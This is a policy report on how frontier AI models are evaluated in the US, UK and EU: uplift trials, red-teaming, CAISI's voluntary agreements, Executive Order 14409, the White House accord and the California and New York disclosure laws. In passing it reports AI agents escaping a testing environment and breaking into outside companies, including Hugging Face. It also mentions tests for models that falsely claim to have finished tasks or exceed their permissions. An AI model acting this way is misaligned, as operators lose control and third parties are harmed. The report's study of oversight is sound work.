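# Evaluating frontier AI: what governments want, what companies must do, and how evaluators get access

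## What a frontier AI evaluation is and what governments have said they want

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It examines what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models, and the United States and Britain each have a government office that tests them too. Those offices mostly depend on the companies' consent. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether this arrangement is good enough and, if not, what should replace it.

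"Frontier" has no single legal meaning. Lawmakers have defined it by training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), by the company's revenue, and by what the model can do in tests. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss a small model with a dangerous capability. Setting the threshold by capability addresses that danger directly, but then somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duty to test it applies.

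### What evaluators test

Capability tests measure what a model can do when a skilled user gets the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through laboratory work. Getting the most out of a model takes work, known as elicitation, which includes better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Poor elicitation produces a low score that reflects the tester's work more than the model's ability.

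Evaluators separately test a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For instance, they check whether it claims to have finished a task when it has not, or exceeds its permissions. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a company uses to stop users with bad intentions from misusing the model. A model with a dangerous capability may still have good safeguards. Outsiders can also examine the company by checking whether it ran the tests it promised, who could overrule the results, and how well it guards the model against theft.

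One kind of capability test measures "uplift", the extra success people have at a harmful task when a model helps them. On 24 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, published draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump made the federal government's name for AI by executive order, as Dinner reports from inside NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026).

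In a hypothetical test, an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help a novice with dangerous biology. She can't have volunteers attempt the real thing, so she picks a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills. She recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and randomly assigns 40 to use the internet alone and 40 to use the internet and the model. She uses a version of the model with its refusals switched off because she is measuring its capability, not its safeguards. Judges who don't know which group each participant is in mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. Ten participants (25%) pass without the model and 18 (45%) pass with it, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

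That estimate is imprecise. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 10 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to roughly 40. Suppose the company's safety framework (its published policy on what it does when a test result reaches a threshold) bars release without stronger safeguards if uplift is 15 points or more. The estimate is above that threshold, but the true figure could easily be below it. The company could add the safeguards anyway. It could pay for a larger trial, though halving the interval takes about four times as many people. Or it could argue that the harmless procedure is too unlike the real one to count, and release the model. Much of the argument over outside testing is about who should make that decision.

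A red-team exercise is looser than this. Red-teamers attack a model with whatever tricks they can think of. In the example, they would try to get dangerous help from the released version, which has its refusals on. One success proves that the model has a weakness but gives no pass rate, and failing to find a weakness proves rather little. An auditor starts from a stated standard and checks whether the company meets it. In the example, she would check whether the company ran the trial described in its system card (the report a company publishes with a model) and kept to its own 15-point rule. She might rerun the trial or only read the records.

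### Why a standard does not produce a test

With finished guidance, the evaluator in the example would know how to run her trial well, but she would still need an unreleased model with its refusals switched off, money for 80 volunteers, and someone who had to act on the result.

The Associated Press makes a useful comparison with cars, in a story that ran in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The US road safety agency puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. One reason this works is that anybody can buy a car. Nobody outside the company can buy a model that the company has not released. For testing to happen and to count, then, several things have to be in place besides a written method:

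- Somebody needs a duty to test, or at least a reason. A law can supply it, and so can a customer's contract or a company's wish to stay on good terms with a government.
- The evaluator has to be competent both in the subject, such as biology or network security, and in elicitation.
- She needs access, often before release and often to more than the public gets.
- Someone has to pay. The Associated Press puts the American testing office's budget at $10 million a year.
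- The test itself has to be safe to run. A model that is good at breaking into networks needs a sealed one to practise on, and NIST now lists key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation among its testing office's publications.
- The results have to reach people outside the company, in enough detail for them to judge.
- Someone with the power to delay a release, demand a fix or cancel a purchase has to respond to what the evaluator finds.

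These parts make up an evaluation ecosystem and depend on one another. A generous budget is of little use without access, and neither helps much if nobody uses the findings.

### The government institutes

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and sat within NIST. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as advancing the science of AI safety and developing tests, evaluations and guidelines.

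On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The office stayed inside NIST.

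Testing survived the change. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, lists six tasks that Lutnick gave the centre. It was to:

1. serve as industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research;
2. run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
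3. lead evaluations of American and adversary systems;
4. work with other agencies on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves;
5. establish voluntary agreements with AI companies;
6. help NIST with guidelines and with American dominance of international standards.

The list emphasises national security and foreign rivals. It includes no power to demand a model from anyone. Instead, under the fifth task, the centre has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

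A Commerce Secretary can withdraw a mandate that a predecessor issued. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed a bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, that would have authorised a similar centre in statute. The office has also changed names again, and by 12 October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* uses that name and relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. The office was called CAISI for most of the period relevant here.

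### What the Action Plan recommends

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, is the fullest statement of what the US government wants from evaluation. Two of its sections discuss testing, each with a different purpose.

"Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" is mostly about whether AI systems perform reliably enough for regulated industries and government agencies to use them. It contains five recommendations. NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines so that federal agencies can evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies should support the science of measuring AI models. CAISI should bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation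 should invest in testbeds, secure real-world settings for piloting AI in fields such as farming, transport and healthcare. The Commerce Department should convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, to develop new measurement techniques.

The section on national security, twelve pages later, is closer to what most people mean by testing frontier models. It says CAISI should evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI should also assess the security vulnerabilities, including hidden backdoors, and the foreign influence that could come with adversaries' AI systems. Federal agencies should prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI, the national security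 agencies and research institutions should build national security evaluations and keep them up to date.

All nine recommendations are for agencies, which are urged but not ordered to publish, support, convene, invest, evaluate, recruit and build. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed both sections but pointed out on the day of publication that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. His *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) also calls the science of evaluation "still in its infancy". Companies appear only as partners, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to government. The closest either section comes to obliging companies to do anything is a sentence suggesting that regulators "should explore" evaluations when they apply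 existing law.

The White House plan recommends compulsory conditions on federal funding and contracts, but none that would make a developer submit a model for testing. It recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their orders and customers, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends that the government contract only with developers of frontier language models who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". For open models, it leaves the decision whether and how to release one "fundamentally up to the developer".

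The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, pointed out this problem early. Its *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* welcomed the evaluation measures but argued that they leave a gap around whether private systems are safe, secure and interpretable, and that closing it would take independent assurance. That seems right, because an agency could carry out all five ecosystem recommendations without any outsider examining an unreleased model.

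### Progress by August 2026

In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in the whole plan. As of 27 August 2026, it rates seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and finds that the other 33 cannot be verified from the public record. It observes that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. That favours the evaluation recommendations, several of which require little more than publishing documents and convening meetings.

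Model evaluation is one of the areas where the Wilson Center sees more movement. It cites CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with UK AISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3. All three models come from Chinese companies. NIST describes the first two as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so CAISI didn't need permission to test those two. Getting access to an unreleased American model is harder.

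Agencies have also acted on other items. The National Science Foundation has funded testbeds in agriculture, transportation and disaster response, and NIST has published a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that NIST also relaunched the consortium on 29 May 2026 with six task groups, including one on evaluation methods and one on chemical and biological security. It is hard to judge how much to expect from the consortium. It had grown to about 280 members since 2024, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

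The weakest part of the process comes after a test. The Wilson Center could not tell how agencies use CAISI's findings in procurement, critical infrastructure or anything else. It attributes this to confusion in the industry about what benchmarks are good for. That may be part of the reason, but the plan's evaluation sections also contain no instruction for agencies to act on a finding. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI could help. Publication is also uncertain. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, although NIST's list of CAISI's work does include an entry on GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August.

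### Four positions

People who would keep this arrangement and people who would change it fall into roughly four camps, though some would combine the approaches. The first wants companies to keep giving government testers access through voluntary agreements, because it expects testers to achieve more through cooperation than compulsion. The second wants a law requiring companies to evaluate their own models and disclose the results. The third wants government to review the most capable models before release, in some versions with the power to hold a model back. The fourth wants to require regular audits of companies by independent private bodies that the government licenses or recognises.

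## The case for voluntary testing agreements between companies and governments

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies should give government evaluators access to their models because both sides benefit. The Trump administration has based its policy on this idea. Several of the largest AI companies have agreed to it, while accepting that parts of the arrangement could later become law.

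### Why supporters prefer agreements

Companies and governments can reach voluntary agreements quickly. The American testing office had its first two within a year of the executive order that led to its creation. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a safety accord less than three months after OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies. Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that the accord "beats years of rulemaking" by agencies that move far more slowly than the technology. Agreements are also easy to change. A legislature can make a law flexible by leaving the details to an agency, but writing those rules is the slow part of the process.

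Supporters also expect a company to be more candid with a tester who can't punish it. A company that tells a regulator about unfixed weaknesses before release may be supplying evidence for a fine or a delay, whereas a partner would help fix them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that working with the US institute "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks". IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defending the administration's policy in similar terms, as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

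The best evidence for the candour argument is that developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, even though such models are sensitive and no law requires developers to share them. This doesn't show that they would share less under a legal duty. Nobody can compare the two yet, because the United States has no compulsory federal scheme for handing over models.

An evaluator testing whether a model could help with a nuclear weapon, or with an attack on a military network, may have to compare its answers with classified information. Government testers can do this, but most private ones can't. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, gave "the national security implications at stake" as a reason for federal leadership in testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The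 need for classified information is a good argument for having government testers but a weaker one for making the tests voluntary, since a law could require the same tests under the same security.

A better argument for voluntary agreements is that testing methods are still immature. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that AI companies and outside evaluators agree that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, companies could be stuck running them long after researchers had found better ones. Under an agreement, the two sides can drop a bad test the following week. Cooper praised CAISI as the place for "advancing evaluation and measurement science" and for convening companies "on a voluntary basis around responsible practices".

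On this view, governments and companies should try out testing voluntarily first, and governments should legislate once they know what works. The September accord allows for this: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But it sets no date for legislation and no criteria for judging when the methods are ready, so the trial period can last as long as it suits the participants.

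### How an agreement works

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements, memorandums of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the memorandums went further by letting government staff examine the models.

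CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes most of the process:

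1. The company gives CAISI access to a model before the public gets it, often in a version with weakened safeguards or none.
2. CAISI tests the model for capabilities and risks that bear on national security. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.
3. Those evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes.
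4. CAISI and the company share information, and the company decides what to change. NIST's phrase for the changes is "voluntary product improvements".
5. CAISI may assess the model again after its release.

Suppose CAISI finds that a model with its refusals switched off can break into a well-defended network. CAISI can show the company how the model did it and suggest a filter. The company might add the filter or postpone the release. It might also decide that its existing safeguards are good enough and release the model on schedule, which CAISI has no power to prevent.

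By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a lot for a small office, and it shows that the agreements produce real testing. It is hard to conclude much more from the number, because NIST did not break it down by company or say how many evaluations took place before release or how long the testers had.

NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. Flexible terms help a tester who needs a new kind of access at short notice, but they would equally help a company that wanted to offer less.

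Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but its count of five leaves out Meta.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way of measuring models and a framework for getting access to them.

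A "classified benchmarking process" measures advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The section does not cover biology or chemistry, so a model that was dangerous in those fields but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

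Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, only consults on the design, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Under the voluntary access framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

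The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, government access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release. A company that skipped the trusted partners would give the government a month at most. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review period, according to IAPP.

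Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Supporters see this as the main safeguard because it lets a company cooperate without worrying that it is helping to build a licensing system. But the sentence limits only that section of the order. It doesn't bind Congress or remove the government's powers under other laws. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how, by July, the administration had used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company deciding whether to volunteer for testing presumably has such cases in mind, so its consent isn't entirely free.

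In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu accepts a voluntary scheme but finds the order's version hard to trust. She objects mainly that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake. The order also contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

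She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but she thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This looks like a sensible fix. Developers would still decide whether to take part.

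### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists six company signatories: the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump signed too. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign, although his company has a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the companies with announced testing agreements in May.

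Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. First, the company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what people intend) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will make its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

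Under the CAISI agreements, evaluators examine a model, while the accord's external assessors examine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". None of the accord's four layers gives government testers access to anything. The accord's wording would allow an auditor who visits once a year, although Townhall claims that the companies agreed to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. Anthropic has separately arranged for embedded evaluators. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its assessor, and two companies could both report clean assessments after very different amounts of scrutiny.

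The accord has no legal force if a company breaks a pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The company's own board committee would probably be the first body to notice a breach. The company would also have to worry about its reputation, its customers and the possibility that Congress would legislate after all. These pressures may be considerable for a company whose name appears beside the president's, but they depend on someone outside the company learning of the breach, and nothing in the four layers requires the auditor's findings to be public.

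iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that, after a further meeting with the government, the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The oversight committees are to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether the companies are complying with the accord. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by then will at least have missed a deadline it announced itself.

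### Britain's version

UK AISI also tests models with the companies' cooperation. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model in June 2024, two months before the first American agreements. UK AISI shared its results with the American institute. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding, under which they share research and work on a common approach to testing.

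UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. The British government said in the July 2024 King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later Transformer still described the institute as lacking such powers. A developer that declined to share a model with UK AISI would be in much the same legal position as one that declined to share it with CAISI.

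The British institute nevertheless seems to benefit more from the arrangement. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported problems that were classified or that the companies left out. Transformer also finds UK AISI the more influential of the two within its own government. The institute contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

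Britain is probably the best evidence for voluntary testing. Its experience suggests that a government office can find serious problems in unreleased models, and have companies acknowledge them publicly, without any power to compel them. UK AISI has several times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so CAISI's weakness may come partly from its size and its standing in Washington, and less from its reliance on consent.

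### Nobody has to act on the results

The main objection to voluntary testing is that no one has to act on the results. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is "legally obliged to listen" to CAISI. Even if an evaluator found that a model gives dangerous help to novices and explained the finding clearly, the company could still release the model the next day.

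The objection applies to government agencies as well as companies. When the administration blocked Mythos and Fable, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which came from a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. If that is right, the government made its most drastic decision about a frontier model without relying much on the office it had set up to test them.

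Supporters reasonably reply that companies do fix vulnerabilities that government testers report. But a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw that would embarrass it or harm its customers. The agreements offer no assurance that it would act on a finding when doing so required a major sacrifice, such as delaying a launch or removing a capability that customers want. A record of small fixes isn't much of a guide to what a company would do in that situation.

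One response is to write the testing office's role into law while keeping participation voluntary, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do for CAISI. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June 2026. Transformer expects the change to help insulate the office from political pressure and attract staff. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Companies could still ignore the office's findings.

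### The halt to publication

Publicity could partly make up for this lack of authority, because a company would find it harder to ignore a finding that its customers had read. During 2026, however, the public saw less of CAISI's work.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website within a week of publishing it. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 May, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to her request for comment. The Next Web cautioned, in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, that the deletion didn't necessarily mean the government had cancelled the programme. That seems right, since CAISI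 went on testing models, but the deletion removed an official account of what the companies had agreed to.

In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, the officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and acted amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep evaluating models and sharing its results within the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

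In an official comment that explained little, Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". The concern about misuse is a fair reason to withhold details such as how a model broke into a network, which could help an attacker do the same, but not to withhold whether a test took place or whether the model passed.

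Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking for the specific justification for removing the agreement details and blocking the reports by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan.

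The halt was only partial. In July the office published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model, and NIST's later entry on GLM-5.3 covers another Chinese model. The office, by then renamed CAISSI, also worked with the NSA and CISA to issue ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, therefore slightly overstates the halt in saying that the office "has stopped publishing its research". The gap in reports on unreleased American models matters most for voluntary testing.

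The same Associated Press story cites two former officials who said the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. The office had not had a permanent director since Fall resigned in July. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of the story, adds that the White House didn't answer specific questions about the office and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

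## The case for a legal duty to evaluate and disclose

A company can leave a voluntary testing agreement, or never sign one. Supporters of a legal duty want the law to require frontier developers to assess their own models for dangerous capabilities and report the results, and a regulator to check the reports and penalise false ones. California has had a law of this kind since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a stricter version, which its executive arm, the European Commission, has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

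### Why supporters would leave the testing to the company

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else. Its staff have watched the model through every stage of training. They can switch off its refusals, train it further to bring out a hidden ability, and run the same test a thousand times on the company's computers. An outside evaluator with a few weeks' access has to learn much of what the staff already know from scratch. A duty on companies also doesn't depend on a government hiring enough testers. And if the law lets companies choose the test, it can't force them to keep using a bad one.

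One worry is that companies would be evaluating their own models. Supporters answer that prosecutors, customers and employees can use a company's published claims against it. If the 15-point rule in the biology example is only an internal policy, a manager can drop it the night before a launch. But if the company has published the rule and the law penalises breaking it, an employee who sees the 20-point result knows that releasing the model without stronger safeguards would be illegal.

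Lawmakers also wanted to bring less careful companies up to the standard of the others. The findings at the start of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Voluntary disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage. If it reports that its model gave novices real help with biology and its rival reports nothing, the rival's model may look safer. Requiring both companies to report removes some of that disadvantage.

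### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Under the law, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

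The law is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

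A large frontier developer has to do the following:

1. Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased models against theft and manages the risks of using its models internally.
2. Publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".
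3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
4. Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework.

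Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a basic report on matters such as a model's intended uses.

SB 53 does not require companies to run any specific test or undergo outside evaluation. A large developer has to describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far it used them, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. After that veto, Newsom convened a policy working group, whose final report recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but lawmakers left them out of SB 53.

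Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty section (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a huge model and publishes nothing faces no penalty under it. For the smallest company it covers, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

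Suppose the company in the biology example is large enough for the law to apply and releases its model without the safeguards it promised. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million because the company broke its own framework, and a further penalty if the company wrote in its transparency report that the trial had measured an uplift of 5 points. But if the company wrote that the trial found no clear evidence of uplift, it could point out that the confidence interval started at about zero, and the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

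The company could also change its rule without anyone's permission. A large developer that modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the company could raise its threshold from 15 points to 25 in the week of the launch and explain the change afterwards. Having to explain it publicly is probably worth something.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState. Lawmakers dropped that requirement before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which also gives the signing dates.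 The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

The two laws now share the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same list of what a company must publish. New York's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", which California's does not. Like California, New York requires a company only to disclose how far it used outside evaluators. The main differences are these:

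| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration of large developers | None | A disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
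| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

New York's new office could matter more than the higher penalties. Morrison Foerster notes that the office has broad power to make rules and can add reporting or publication requirements. The office could presumably require companies to report how many attempts they gave a model at each task, or which version they tested, without waiting for the legislature. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

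Neither state requires companies to give outsiders access to their models. An audit law in Illinois and two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, go further.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

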